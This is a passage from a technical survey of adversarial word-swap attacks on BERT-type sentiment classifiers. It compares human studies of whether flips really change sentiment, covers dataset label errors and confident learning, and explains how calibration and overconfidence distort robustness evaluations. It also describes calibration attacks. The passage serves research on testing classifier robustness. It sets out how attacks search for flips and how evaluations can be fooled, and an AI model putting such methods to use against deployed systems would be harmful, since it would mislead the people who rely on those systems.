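We can turn this difference into a rough estimate of how many texts changed their sentiment. Let A be the share of unaltered texts on which readers match the dataset, B the same share for altered texts, and c the share of altered texts whose sentiment has reversed. If readers are equally reliable on both kinds of text, then they match the dataset either because the sentiment is unchanged and they read it correctly, or because it has reversed and they misread it:

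B = (1 − c)A + c(1 − A)

Solving for c gives

c = (A − B) / (2A − 1)

For Meng and Wattenhofer's reviews, c is about 2%. For all nine attacks in the 2023 study together, it is 22%, but the attacks differ enormously:

| Attack | Altered texts given the dataset's label | Estimated share with reversed sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| IGA (a genetic attack) | 87.5% | 2% |
| Kuleshov (a greedy attack) | 86.8% | 3% |
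| TextFooler | 85.9% | 4% |
| FGA (a faster genetic attack) | 84.2% | 6% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 18% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 23% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 33% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 43% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 43% |

Each rate comes from roughly 200 answers, so differences of a few points mean little. For the top four attacks, Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant difference from the unaltered texts. TextFooler's result is consistent with Hauser and colleagues' estimate that only about 4% of TextFooler's attacks preserve the meaning, because preserving the meaning is a stricter test than keeping the sentiment label.

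The last column is correct only if every text is clearly positive or clearly negative. Participants couldn't mark a text as neutral or nonsensical, so they presumably guessed on such texts. This forced choice is easy to analyse, but it can't separate label artefacts from indeterminate flips. If participants labelled every clear text correctly and split their guesses evenly on unclear ones, BAE's 55.4% could mean that 45% of its texts had reversed their sentiment and none were unclear, or that 89% were unclear and none had reversed. In the first case 55% of the flips would be real, and in the second only 11%.

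### Attacks that reverse the verdict

BAE's low rates of label preservation are consistent across studies. It tied for last among the nine attacks in the 2023 study, came last of twelve on SST-2 in Asthana and colleagues' data, and tied for last among the automated attacks in the 2021 experiment, with 82%. This is unsurprising, since the language model BAE uses to choose replacement words can produce words with the opposite meaning.

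Asthana and colleagues show several attacks on an SST-2 sentence that says a film is touching and amusing in places but leaves the viewer "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". BAE changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied", and the prediction became positive. The edit made the sentence itself positive, so this flip is a label artefact. TextFooler changed the same word to "incensed" and, less sensibly, "winds up" to "gusty up", and the prediction again became positive. An incensed viewer is even less happy than a dissatisfied one, so this flip is real.

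BAE made similar changes in other examples. It replaced "never manages" with "still manages" in a sentence about a film bringing its characters and ideas together, and "sure to please" with "sure to deter" in a description of another film. Both predictions changed in the direction a reader would expect.

CLARE also takes its words from a language model, but its results are less consistent. It did far worse than TextFooler in the 2023 study, while *Single Word Change is All You Need* reports the opposite.

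### Asking whether a given label fits

The MIT group took 100 MR sentences that TextFooler, CLARE and their own SP-Attack had all flipped for BERT-type classifiers. They showed each altered sentence to two Mechanical Turk workers and asked whether it belonged to a particular label. The workers could agree, disagree or say they weren't sure. The share of "agree" answers was 69% for TextFooler, 83% for CLARE and 93% for SP-Attack. The two workers gave the same answer for 79% of the sentences.

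All three attacks used the same 100 sentences, so none had easier material. Their ranking also follows the number of words they change, since SP-Attack always changes a single word and CLARE makes single-word changes more often than TextFooler. But the attacks also choose their words differently, so the comparison doesn't show that changing fewer words explains the ranking.

The question is a weakness because workers who see a proposed label may simply agree with it, particularly when the sentence is hard to interpret. Strictly speaking, their answers aren't reader labels. The 93% for SP-Attack therefore deserves some suspicion. The group notes that the ten words best able to flip predictions on MR are mostly negative ones such as "never", and putting "never" into a sentence will often reverse its meaning. The attack's filter for similarity and fluency may remove most of these cases. Without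 ratings of the original sentences, it's hard to know how much the wording of the question added to the 93%.

But a tendency to agree would raise all three rates, so it can't explain why TextFooler and CLARE switched order. One possible reason is that the MIT group accepted an altered sentence only if its similarity to the original was above 0.8, while Dyrmishi and colleagues used each attack's default settings. Another is that the MIT sample contains only sentences on which all three attacks worked. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

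### How many readers must agree

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and SememePSO, to five language tasks, including SST-2. To build a test set with reliable labels, they kept an altered text only if at least four of five annotators chose the original label. About 10% of the altered texts passed, the lowest figure in this literature. Wang and colleagues describe the rest as texts that changed the original meaning or misled the annotators too.

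The 90% figure covers all five tasks, and some of the methods rewrite or add whole sentences, so it doesn't show that 90% of flips on sentiment classifiers are artefacts. The researchers also filtered the texts automatically before annotators saw them, removing those that failed to fool all three of the classifiers they used and those with more than 15% of the words changed. The 10% that the annotators accepted seems to be a share of all the texts generated, including those filtered out. If the filters had removed 70% of the texts, for example, the annotators would have accepted one in three of those they saw.

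The four-vote rule is also much stricter than the rules in the other studies. Imagine that every reader has a 70% chance of choosing the original label for every text, independently of the other readers. Counting individual answers, as Dyrmishi and colleagues do, gives 70%. Taking the majority of five, as Meng and Wattenhofer do, gives

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 83.7%

Requiring four votes out of five gives

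5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 52.8%

Depending on the rule, the same readers and texts thus give figures from 53% to 84%. The choice of rule matters less when the texts are clear. If every reader agreed that 70% of the texts had kept their sentiment and the rest had reversed, all three rules would give 70%.

A strict rule makes sense for building a test set, because it's better to throw away good examples than to keep mislabelled ones. But when the same rule is used to estimate how many flips are real, it counts every text on which two readers dissent as a failure of the attack.

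### When people choose the words

In the 2021 experiment, people were much worse than algorithms at keeping the original sentiment. Only 58% of the 43 participants' successful attacks kept it, compared with 82% to 93% for the four automated methods, although the participants had instructions to preserve meaning and grammar and had practised on other reviews first. The participants' swaps also moved the average sentiment rating by 1.15 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 to 0.47 for the automated attacks.

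The researchers don't explain this. A plausible reason is that the website showed participants how each swap changed the classifier's prediction, but not whether it changed the sentiment. A person who is stuck knows which words would make the review less negative, and must be strongly tempted to use them.

The researchers also collected ratings for failed attacks, where the prediction had stayed the same:

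| Attack | Sentiment kept, prediction changed | Sentiment kept, prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 90% |
| BAE | 82% | 97% |
| Genetic attack | 86% | 98% |

TextFooler and SememePSO don't appear in the table because they almost never failed. The sentiment changed in 10% of the 87 failed human attempts, or about nine reviews, and these are probably missed errors. Missed errors were rare for the automated attacks, at 2% to 3%, and some of those may be disagreements among the raters.

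The right-hand column is also a rough substitute for unaltered texts. BAE changed words in the reviews of both columns, but 18% of the reviews that flipped RoBERTa's prediction had lost their sentiment, compared with 3% of those that didn't. Some of the difference may arise because the reviews that didn't flip the prediction had a clearer verdict before they were altered. But a competent classifier should also produce such a difference, because its prediction is more likely to change when the sentiment does. A count of only the flips therefore includes a higher share of artefacts than a count of all the altered reviews.

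### Which differences in design matter

The five studies that report a share of preserved labels differ in nearly every respect.

| Study | Texts | Question | Rule for unclear answers | Match on unaltered texts | Match on altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthana and colleagues | IMDB, SST-2 | Rate from 1 to 5 | Neutral median counts against the attack | Not reported | TextFooler: 41% and 43% |
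| *Single Word Change is All You Need* | MR | Does this label fit? | "Not sure" counts against the attack | Not reported | TextFooler: 69% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | IMDB, MR, Yelp | Positive or negative? | No neutral option | 88.8% | TextFooler: 85.9% |
| Meng and Wattenhofer | IMDB | Which label? | Majority of five | 92% | Their own attack: 90% |
| The 2021 experiment | IMDB | Rate from 1 to 5 | Neutral average left out | Reported as a correlation of 0.89 | TextFooler: 93% |

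The two lowest rates for TextFooler come from the two studies that counted unclear answers against the attack and reported no results for unaltered texts. This suggests that how a study measures the rate affects the result, but the five studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. None of them had readers judge the same altered texts under two different sets of rules, which would be an easy way to measure how much the question asked and the treatment of unclear answers affect the rate.

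Text length should also matter, because a long review repeats its verdict. In the 2021 experiment, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which sounds like praise on its own. Raters who read the whole review gave it an average of 1.0, the most negative rating possible. However, Asthana and colleagues found almost the same rates for IMDB reviews as for the much shorter SST-2 sentences. Careless ratings could have hidden a difference, since they pull the rates for both datasets towards the same value.

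The choice of replacement words seems to affect whether a review keeps its sentiment more than the number of swaps, which can't fully explain the result. In the 2021 experiment, BAE's reviews lost their sentiment more often than TextFooler's, even though, among the reviews that kept their sentiment, BAE changed 4.0% of the words and TextFooler changed 8.4%.

The results of Dyrmishi and colleagues deserve the most weight because their participants didn't know the reference labels, labelled unaltered texts as well as altered ones, and judged nine attacks under the same conditions. On this evidence, most of TextFooler's flips on a BERT-type classifier leave the sentiment intact, while a large share of BAE's and CLARE's don't.

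These figures may not apply as well to newer models. *Single Word Change is All You Need* appeared in *Expert Systems* in 2025, but its classifiers are BERT and close relatives of BERT. Attacks on large language models often have to change more words, so the altered texts probably keep their sentiment less often.

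## Where the original labels come from and when they are wrong

A label can be wrong before anyone alters the text. In the experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants rejected the dataset's label for 11% of the unaltered texts. Some of those rejections must have been mistakes, but others probably reflect how the datasets got their labels. IMDB, Yelp and MR take their labels from ratings, and only SST-2 uses labels from people who read the texts to judge their sentiment.

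### Four labelling rules

| Dataset | Source of the label | Negative | Positive | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | The writer's score for the film, out of 10 | 4 or less | 7 or more | 5 and 6 |
| Yelp | The writer's star rating for the business | 1 and 2 stars | 3 and 4 stars, as published | 5 stars, as published |
| MR | Rotten Tomatoes' verdict on the full review | "Rotten" | "Fresh" | No middle category |
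| SST-2 | The average of three readers' ratings of the sentence | Below neutral | Above neutral | Neutral sentences, about 20% |

The IMDB cut-offs appear on Papers with Code's summary page, *IMDb Movie Reviews*, which also gives a limit of 30 reviews per film. Stanford, which distributes the dataset, calls the reviews "highly polar". That description fits a score of 1 or 10 better than a 4 or a 7, since someone who gives a film 7 out of 10 may spend half the review on its faults. The dataset has no reviews with a score of 5 or 6, so results on IMDB don't show how a classifier handles the most lukewarm reviews.

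Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, write that they labelled Yelp reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with three or four as positive, a rule that oddly omits five stars. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentiment Classification on Business Reviews* (2017) takes this to mean that they dropped the five-star reviews. If so, the positive class excludes the most enthusiastic reviews but includes three-star ones.

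The paper's own results give some reason to doubt the published rule. The best model at predicting the exact number of stars was right only 62% of the time, presumably because neighbouring ratings are hard to tell apart. With two labels, the best model reached 95.6% accuracy, which is surprisingly high if two-star reviews were labelled negative and three-star reviews positive. The researchers may have left out the three-star reviews, but the paper doesn't mention this.

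MR has a different problem, because its labels describe full reviews while the classifier sees only snippets. Bo Pang and Lillian Lee, who published the dataset in 2005, collected 10,662 snippets from Rotten Tomatoes and gave each one the site's verdict on the review it came from. A critic who likes a film overall can still write a damning sentence about it, and that sentence goes into MR as positive.

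Socher, Perelygin and colleagues collected new labels for the same snippets in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). They removed 57 snippets that weren't in English and split the rest into 11,855 sentences. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each sentence, and every phrase within it, on a slider with 25 positions from very negative to very positive. The workers saw the phrases in random order so that one rating wouldn't influence the next.

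Many sentences were close to neutral. The two-label version leaves these out and keeps 9,613 sentences, including 1,821 for testing. Each label describes the sentence itself, as a reader label should, but depends on only three people's judgments.

### Wrong labels, mixed texts and disputed texts

*Working with Label Errors in NLP* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) reproduces an IMDB review that the dataset wrongly labels negative. The reviewer left the cinema a little jittery, found the film better than expected, wondered why it hadn't made more money and concluded, "Definitely would recommend." The reviewer may have clicked the wrong score, or may have been a harsh marker who gives a 4 to films worth seeing.

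MR contains wrong labels too. One snippet reads, "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine." Socher and colleagues explain that Rotten Tomatoes marked it "fresh" because the full review gave the film three stars out of five. They add that most people wouldn't consider the snippet positive.

In other cases readers may agree about what a text means, but neither label describes it well. One sentence in the Stanford treebank says that a film has "slow and repetitive parts" but "just enough spice to keep it interesting". The treebank labels it positive. That is defensible because the part after "but" usually carries the writer's conclusion, but the label doesn't reflect the criticism. If an attack changed only "just" to "barely", many readers would probably call the sentence negative.

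Readers can also reasonably disagree. "Light, cute and forgettable" is positive in MR, and the three workers gave it an average of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who wants an undemanding evening could take it as a recommendation, and someone else as a dismissal. Socher and colleagues don't print the separate ratings, and we can't tell from the average whether the workers agreed, since ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same average as three ratings of 0.7.

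Disagreement of this kind was common. The average variance of the ratings was 9.72 on the 25-position slider, or a standard deviation of about three positions. Neighbouring descriptions on the slider, such as "neutral" and "somewhat positive", are four positions apart.

A flip on a mixed or disputed text is indeterminate even when the attack replaced a word with a perfect synonym. The classifier is inconsistent, because it makes different predictions for two texts that mean the same thing, but neither prediction is clearly wrong.

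### Confident learning

Checking every label in a large dataset by hand would be expensive, so researchers use a model to pick out the suspicious ones. A common method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed from earlier techniques. For two labels, the version later used on test sets works like this:

1. Get probabilities for each text from a model that wasn't trained on it. The usual way is cross-validation: split the texts into four parts, for example, train on three, apply the model to the fourth, and repeat until every part has had its turn.
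2. Set a threshold for each label. This is the average probability that the model gives the label on texts that carry it.
3. Go through the texts. If the probability of a text's own label reaches that label's threshold, count the label as correct. If the probability of the opposite label reaches the opposite label's threshold, count it as wrong. If both do, go by the higher probability. If neither does, leave the text out of the count.
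4. Scale up the counts for each label to cover the texts left out. This gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
5. Rank all the texts by the probability of the given label minus the probability of the other one. Flag the lowest-ranked texts, taking as many as the estimate in step 4.

Suppose a dataset has 500 reviews labelled negative and 500 labelled positive, and the thresholds are 0.90 for negative and 0.80 for positive. Of the reviews labelled negative, 380 have a negative probability of at least 0.90, 20 have a positive probability of at least 0.80, and 100 reach neither threshold. Leaving out those 100, 20 of 400 labels are counted as wrong, or 5%, which scales up to 25 of the 500. If 396 positive labels are counted as correct and 4 as wrong, the same calculation gives 5. The estimated total is 30 wrong labels, so the method flags the 30 lowest-ranked reviews.

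The separate thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about one label than the other. Here the model tends to be less confident about positive reviews, so a positive probability of 0.80 is strong evidence that a review is positive. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the wrong labels if the model's probabilities are accurate enough to fall on the correct side of each threshold.

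The proof also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the text's true class. This is doubtful for sentiment, because a review that mixes praise and complaint is more likely to be mislabelled than a rave. Chong and colleagues note that real label errors are almost always related to the text. The ranking can still be useful when the assumption fails, but the guarantee no longer holds. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the errors flagged by confident learning didn't match the ones people recognised. People therefore need to check the flagged texts.

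### How many labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Each flagged example selected for checking went to five Mechanical Turk workers, who could choose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the given label, it counted as an error. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged examples, and the estimated error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%.

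Two of the datasets contain sentiment data. For Amazon Reviews, the researchers removed two- and four-star reviews because these are hard to distinguish from one- and five-star reviews. They checked only a sample of the flagged reviews.

| | IMDB test set | Amazon Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 25,000 | 9,996,437 |
| Flagged | 1,310 | 533,249 |
| Checked | 1,310 | 1,000 |
| Workers kept the given label | 585 | 268 |
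| Workers chose the model's label | 173 | 302 |
| No agreement | 552 | 430 |
| Estimated error rate | 2.90% | 3.90% |

The 2.90% for IMDB includes 552 reviews, or 2.2% of the test set, on which the workers didn't agree. Only 173 labels, or 0.69% of the test set, were wrong in the sense that most workers preferred the opposite one. Five votes for two labels would always produce a majority, so at least one worker must have answered "both" or "neither" for each of the 552 reviews. The paper gives no separate counts of those answers for IMDB, so we can't tell how many of these reviews were mixed and how many were disputed.

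These figures are minimums, because nobody checked the reviews that the method hadn't flagged. When Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine unflagged images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, 16% of them had label errors. This raised the estimate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%. The rate for two sentiment labels is presumably much lower, but if even 1% of the 23,690 unflagged IMDB reviews had clearly wrong labels, that would add 237 errors to the 173 already found.

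Direct readings of IMDB reviews also suggest the true error rate could be higher. Gardner and colleagues disagreed with about 6% of the original labels in their sample, and the majority of Meng and Wattenhofer's workers disagreed with 8%. Both figures include the readers' own mistakes, so they don't measure the error rate either.

A better model should find more of the errors. The model that flagged the IMDB reviews was FastText, a simple and fast text classifier. Chong and colleagues instead trained pre-trained language models on each task and ranked the texts by the model's loss:

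loss = −ln p(given label)

A label with a probability of 0.90 has a loss of 0.1, and one with 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. Checking a small share of the texts, starting with those with the highest loss, found many of the errors. This worked better than using models without pre-training or a more complex error-detection method.

For data with two labels, step 5 of confident learning puts the texts in the same order as ranking them by loss. If p is the probability of the given label, step 5 uses the difference p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which falls whenever the loss rises. Any improvement over ranking by loss must therefore come from more accurate probabilities or from a different choice of how many texts to check.

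These were models from 2022 or earlier. A current language model could presumably find more errors and also explain why a label looks wrong. But its training data may include the labels of public datasets like IMDB, so the model's agreement with a label would be weaker evidence than a person's.

### How wrong labels enter attack results

A wrong label affects the attack success rate only if the classifier predicts that label, because attacks normally skip texts where the prediction and label differ. If the classifier predicts negative for the "Definitely would recommend" review, matching the wrong IMDB label, a flip to positive corrects the prediction but counts as a successful attack. If no swap changes the prediction, the evaluation counts the classifier as robust, although its prediction is still wrong.

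Confident learning is poorly suited to finding the wrong labels that affect attack results. It flags texts where a model disagrees with the label, but the attacked classifier agrees with these wrong labels. Confident learning can still find some of them if its model and the attacked classifier make different mistakes, as FastText and BERT sometimes will.

In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 reviews, 30 of them with wrong labels. The classifier agrees with 895 of the 970 correct labels and 5 of the 30 wrong ones, so its measured accuracy is 90%. It is actually right about 920 reviews, because it is also right about the 25 where it disagrees with a wrong label. The attack starts from the 900 reviews where the classifier and the label agree, including the 5 where both are wrong.

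Let m be the number of attacked reviews with wrong labels and q the share of them that flip. Let N be the number of all attacked reviews and s the attack success rate. The share of successes that are really corrections is then

mq / (Ns)

Here m is 5 and N is 900. The table compares two assumptions about q.

| Attack success rate | Successful attacks | Corrections, if all 5 reviews flip | Corrections, if they flip as often as the rest |
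|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 450 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 90 | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 45 | 11.1% | 0.6% |

If mislabelled reviews flip at the same rate as the others, they make up 0.6% of successes whatever the success rate. If they flip more easily, their share can be larger when the success rate is low. They could account for one success in 18 at a success rate of 10%, which is about what Morris and colleagues got with their stricter attack, but they would still hardly matter at 90%.

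If a classifier calls a positive review negative even though most of the words suggest the opposite, the gap between its logits is probably small. The prediction should therefore flip more easily, and replacing one misleading word might be enough. This would not apply if the classifier has learned the same mistake from its training labels and makes it confidently.

Mixed and disputed reviews could have a larger effect than clearly wrong labels because there are more of them. At the rates found for IMDB, a sample of 1,000 reviews would contain about 7 clearly wrong labels and 22 reviews on which workers didn't agree. Suppose the classifier agrees with the label on 11 of those 22 and the attack flips all 11. These indeterminate flips would make up 1.4% of the 810 successes at a 90% attack success rate, but 12% of the 90 successes at a 10% rate.

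Better classifiers and stricter constraints lower an attack's success rate, so label faults can make up more of the remaining successes. Better classifiers may also predict more of the wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 image classifiers on 1,428 ImageNet photographs whose labels had been corrected. NASNet, a large network, predicted the original wrong label for 19.6% of them, compared with 6.5% for the much smaller ResNet-18. On the corrected labels, ResNet-18 ranked first and NASNet 29th.

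The comparison probably favours ResNet-18, because ResNet-50, a related network that came second, was used to flag the photographs and suggest the new labels. But Chong and colleagues also found that when 5% to 15% of the training labels are wrong, language models learn to reproduce human labelling mistakes, and their predictions can then match the same kind of mistake in a test set. The share of clearly wrong labels found in IMDB's test set is well below that range, so if its training labels are about as accurate, a sentiment classifier may learn few such mistakes from them.

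## What a confidence score shows about a flip

Most classifiers can give a confidence score with each prediction. One shortcut would be to count a flip as a real error if the classifier is confident in its new answer, and as noise if it isn't. One published pair fits this rule. In the SST-2 example from Asthana and colleagues, the classifier labelled the "enthusiastic" artefact positive at 62.3% and a misspelled version, which is still a complaint, positive at 91.2%.

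Other examples break the rule. When "terrible" became "horrific" in the IMDB review from Alzantot and colleagues, the classifier labelled an obvious complaint positive with only 59.8% confidence. In the invented review of a date-night romance, the confidence was 87% for the artefact ("creepy") and 67% for the real flip ("winsome"). A good classifier should give a high confidence score when a swap turns praise into an insult, so high confidence is no evidence against an artefact.

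### Where the search stops

The final score depends heavily on when the attack stops. Most attacks stop at the first flip, so the gap between the logits can't pass zero by more than the last swap changed it. Suppose a positive review starts with a gap of 3.5 and each swap lowers it by 1.2. The gap falls to 2.3, then 1.1, then −0.1, and the attack stops with the classifier 52.5% confident in its new label. If the third swap had lowered the gap by 2.5 instead, the attack would have stopped at −1.4, with 80.2% confidence. In both cases, the text could still be praise or could have become a complaint.

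The rule for choosing the last swap also affects how far past the threshold an attack ends. PWWS chooses by score and TextFooler by similarity, so PWWS should tend to end further past it. Hu and colleagues continued their search beyond the first flip, until the decision was wrong by a margin of 0.1 or the queries ran out, so on a yes-or-no question they aimed for a probability of 60% for the wrong answer.

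Published averages suggest that many flips end well past the threshold. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked DeBERTa on MR with PWWS. The classifier's average confidence was 97.1% on the original sentences and 86.0% on the altered ones. The 86.0% may include sentences that the attack failed to flip. However, PWWS flipped about 69% of the test sentences, so even if the classifier had been 100% confident about all the others, its average confidence on the flipped ones would still have been about 80%.

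An attack that stops at the first flip could produce an average confidence of 80%, because 80% corresponds to a gap of only 1.4, which one strong swap can produce. But the average doesn't show the spread, and half the flips could be near 60% and half near 100%. Raina and colleagues don't separate real flips from artefacts, so we can't tell from their figures whether the two kinds tend to have different scores.

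### Calibration and temperature

A score of 80% is easiest to interpret if the classifier is right 80% of the time when it gives that score. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level of confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its size.

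For example, suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews. It gives 60 of them an average confidence of 95% but gets only 51 right, which is 85%. It gives the other 40 an average confidence of 70% and gets 28 right, which is exactly 70%. The calibration error is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points

DeBERTa's average confidence on the original MR sentences was 97.1%, but its accuracy was 89.0%, so it was overconfident by about eight points on average. Its calibration error on those sentences must be at least that large.

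Temperature scaling is a simple correction. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

probabilities = softmax(z / T)

Here z stands for the list of logits. With two labels, this divides the gap by T. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 4 gives a confidence of 98.2%. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 88.1%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 99.97%. The predicted label stays the same, because dividing the gap by a positive number doesn't change its sign. A developer chooses T by finding the value that gives the lowest average loss on a set of labelled texts.

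Raina and colleagues report that a recalibrated version of their DeBERTa model had an average confidence of 90.4% on the original sentences, much closer to its accuracy, and 75.9% on sentences altered by PWWS. A temperature of about 1.6 would roughly account for both changes. If a flip ends with a gap of −1.8, the uncorrected model is 85.8% confident in its new label, and a model corrected with a temperature of 1.6 is 75.5% confident. A rule that trusted only flips above 80% confidence would accept the flip with the first score and reject it with the second, although the text and the prediction are the same.

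### Why calibration doesn't extend to flips

A classifier's confidence in a flip can be unreliable even when the classifier is well calibrated. Calibration describes the average over ordinary texts, but an attack tries many versions of each text and keeps one that crosses the threshold. Dyrmishi and colleagues' results suggest that TextFooler reversed the sentiment of about 4% of the texts it altered, assuming that every text was clearly positive or negative. On that estimate, the classifier was right about only one flip in 25. A confidence of 80% would be far too high for these flips, even if it were accurate for unaltered reviews.

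Hu and colleagues tested what happens to a service that acts automatically only when Jev's confidence is at least 0.8. They used multiple-choice and rating questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently. When they sent the unchanged questions again, 99.4% of the answers met the threshold and none of those was wrong. Under attack, 58.7% met it, and 23.5% of those were wrong. With a threshold of 0.99, only 37.7% passed, and 7.9% of those were still wrong.

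Those results come from tasks other than sentiment classification, and they pool twelve kinds of attack, including inserted arguments and commands, which fooled Jev far more often than synonyms did. Language models had already removed the texts whose correct answer seemed to have changed, so most of the confident wrong answers should be real errors. For the same reason, the results can't show how often Jev is confident when a flip is a label artefact.

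### Starting margin and swing

Two other quantities can explain how a flip came about. The starting margin is the size of the gap before the attack, and the swing is how far the attack moved it. If the classifier gave the old label a probability of p before the attack and gives the new label a probability of q after it, then with two labels

swing = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(q / (1 − q))

The swing is the starting margin plus how far past zero the gap ended. In the "horrific" review, the starting margin was about 1.3 and the gap ended 0.4 past zero, so the swing was about 1.7.

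The swing is more useful than the change in confidence, because the same swing changes the confidence much less when the classifier is already very confident. Temperature still affects the swing, because dividing the logits by 2 halves both the swing and the starting margin. Comparing swings or starting margins between classifiers therefore makes sense only after calibrating both classifiers.

A small starting margin suggests that the original text may have been ambiguous. A calibrated classifier is wrong about 40% of the reviews it labels with 60% confidence, and these reviews will include many of the mixed, disputed and mislabelled ones. But a classifier can also be unsure about a clear text. In the SST-2 example, it gave the original sentence only 63.7% for negative, a margin of 0.6, although "the acting is amateurish" is plainly a criticism. Perhaps it had seen too few examples of "amateurish".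 A small margin is therefore a reason to check the original label, but it can't show what sentiment the altered text expresses.

A large swing after a mild swap suggests that the classifier relies too much on one word. Replacing "charming" with "winsome" moved the invented classifier's gap by 1.2, more than twice its starting margin, though the two words mean nearly the same thing. A swing of 4 from eight swaps is weaker evidence of this than the same swing from one swap, because small changes could have added up.

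But someone still has to decide whether the swap was mild. Replacing "charming" with "dreadful" should also produce a large swing, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. The single-word attack from *Adversarial Gain* produced a large swing, but it shifted the sentence's sentiment too. A change that preserves the sentiment can also produce a larger swing than one that reverses it. Misspelling "amateurish" moved the gap by 2.9, while replacing it with "enthusiastic" moved it by only 1.1.

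### When overconfidence hides flips

Extreme confidence can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. If a swap lowers the gap from 2.0 to 1.8, the confidence falls from 88.1% to 85.8%, and the attack can use that drop to identify the swap as helpful. At a temperature of 0.1, the gaps become 20 and 18, and the confidence scores become 99.9999998% and 99.9999985%. Computers often store such probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which have only about seven significant digits, so both scores round to exactly 100% and the attack measures no change, even though the swap did just as much damage.

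This disrupts two steps of TextFooler. Deleting a word seems to make no difference, so the attack can't rank the words by importance. When it tests replacements, none seems to lower the score, so it leaves the word unchanged. An attacker could use the other label's probability instead, because computers can store very small numbers more precisely than numbers just below 1. That wouldn't help if the service rounds all its scores to a few decimal places.

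Raina and colleagues tested the effect by changing the temperature of their trained DeBERTa model until its average confidence on MR was 99.98%. The adjusted model gives every text the same label as the original, so any flip that works on one also works on the other. They also trained a classifier with DDi-AT, a method from image research meant to make it more robust, and the classifier's confidence unexpectedly rose to 99.97%.

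They then repeated the attacks after calibrating the scores that guide the search. They used the calibrated version only to find altered texts, which they tested on the unmodified classifier. The table gives attack success rates calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Attack | Ordinary DeBERTa | Overconfident version: before → after calibration | DDi-AT: before → after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
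| TextFooler | 80% | 39% → 80% | 36% → 79% |
| PWWS | 77% | 33% → 77% | 31% → 74% |
| BAE | 65% | 58% → 65% | 55% → 64% |
| DeepWordBug | 77% | 26% → 76% | 24% → 74% |

The calibrated attacks undid nearly all of the apparent improvement. This had to be possible for the overconfident version, since it differed from the ordinary model only in temperature. The DDi-AT result is more worrying, because that classifier had different weights and its overconfidence was accidental. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that scales every training update to the same size. When they capped the size of updates instead, average confidence fell to 97.2%, about the same as for ordinary training.

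They also checked whether overconfidence disrupts the ranking of words. For each sentence, they compared the ordinary model's ranking with that of its overconfident version, using a correlation that is 1 if the orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS. The researchers describe the overconfident model's scores as a noisy signal. For TextFooler, the noise presumably comes from rounding, because exact arithmetic would give the same order both times. With two labels, a word whose deletion lowers the gap more also lowers the probability more, whatever the temperature.

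Extreme underconfidence had a smaller effect. At a very high temperature, the model's average confidence was 50.00007%. TextFooler's success rate fell only from 80% to 76%, while DeepWordBug's fell from 77% to 64%. Ordinary calibration didn't repair these scores, so the researchers searched for the temperature at which an attack on a separate set of labelled texts succeeded most often. At that temperature, DeepWordBug's success rate rose to 75%.

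Testing the classifier with flips found on another model is a less reliable check. When the researchers gave the DDi-AT classifier texts that TextFooler had altered to attack the ordinary DeBERTa, only about 40% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 79% after calibration. Testing with borrowed texts can therefore miss most of the false robustness.

Some training methods produced smaller gains that survived calibration. Adding texts altered by DeepWordBug to the training data raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 22.4%, and calibration didn't change this. Training at a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, apparently because the model had to learn logits that were further apart, but clean accuracy fell by one point. These gains were still measured against the reference labels, so they could include missed errors.

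Raina and colleagues tested DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT, and left larger language models to later work. For classifiers like these, they recommend calibrating the scores in every robustness evaluation, because otherwise a low success rate may mean only that the attack couldn't use the scores to guide its search.

### Attacks on confidence itself

An attacker can also change the confidence and leave the label alone. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested this on image classifiers. They describe four forms:

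- **Underconfidence attacks** shrink the lead of the predicted class over its closest rival.
- **Overconfidence attacks** push the probability of the predicted class towards 100%.
- **Maximum miscalibration attacks** lower the confidence of correct answers and raise the confidence of wrong ones.
- **Random confidence attacks** choose a random target score for each image and push the confidence towards it.

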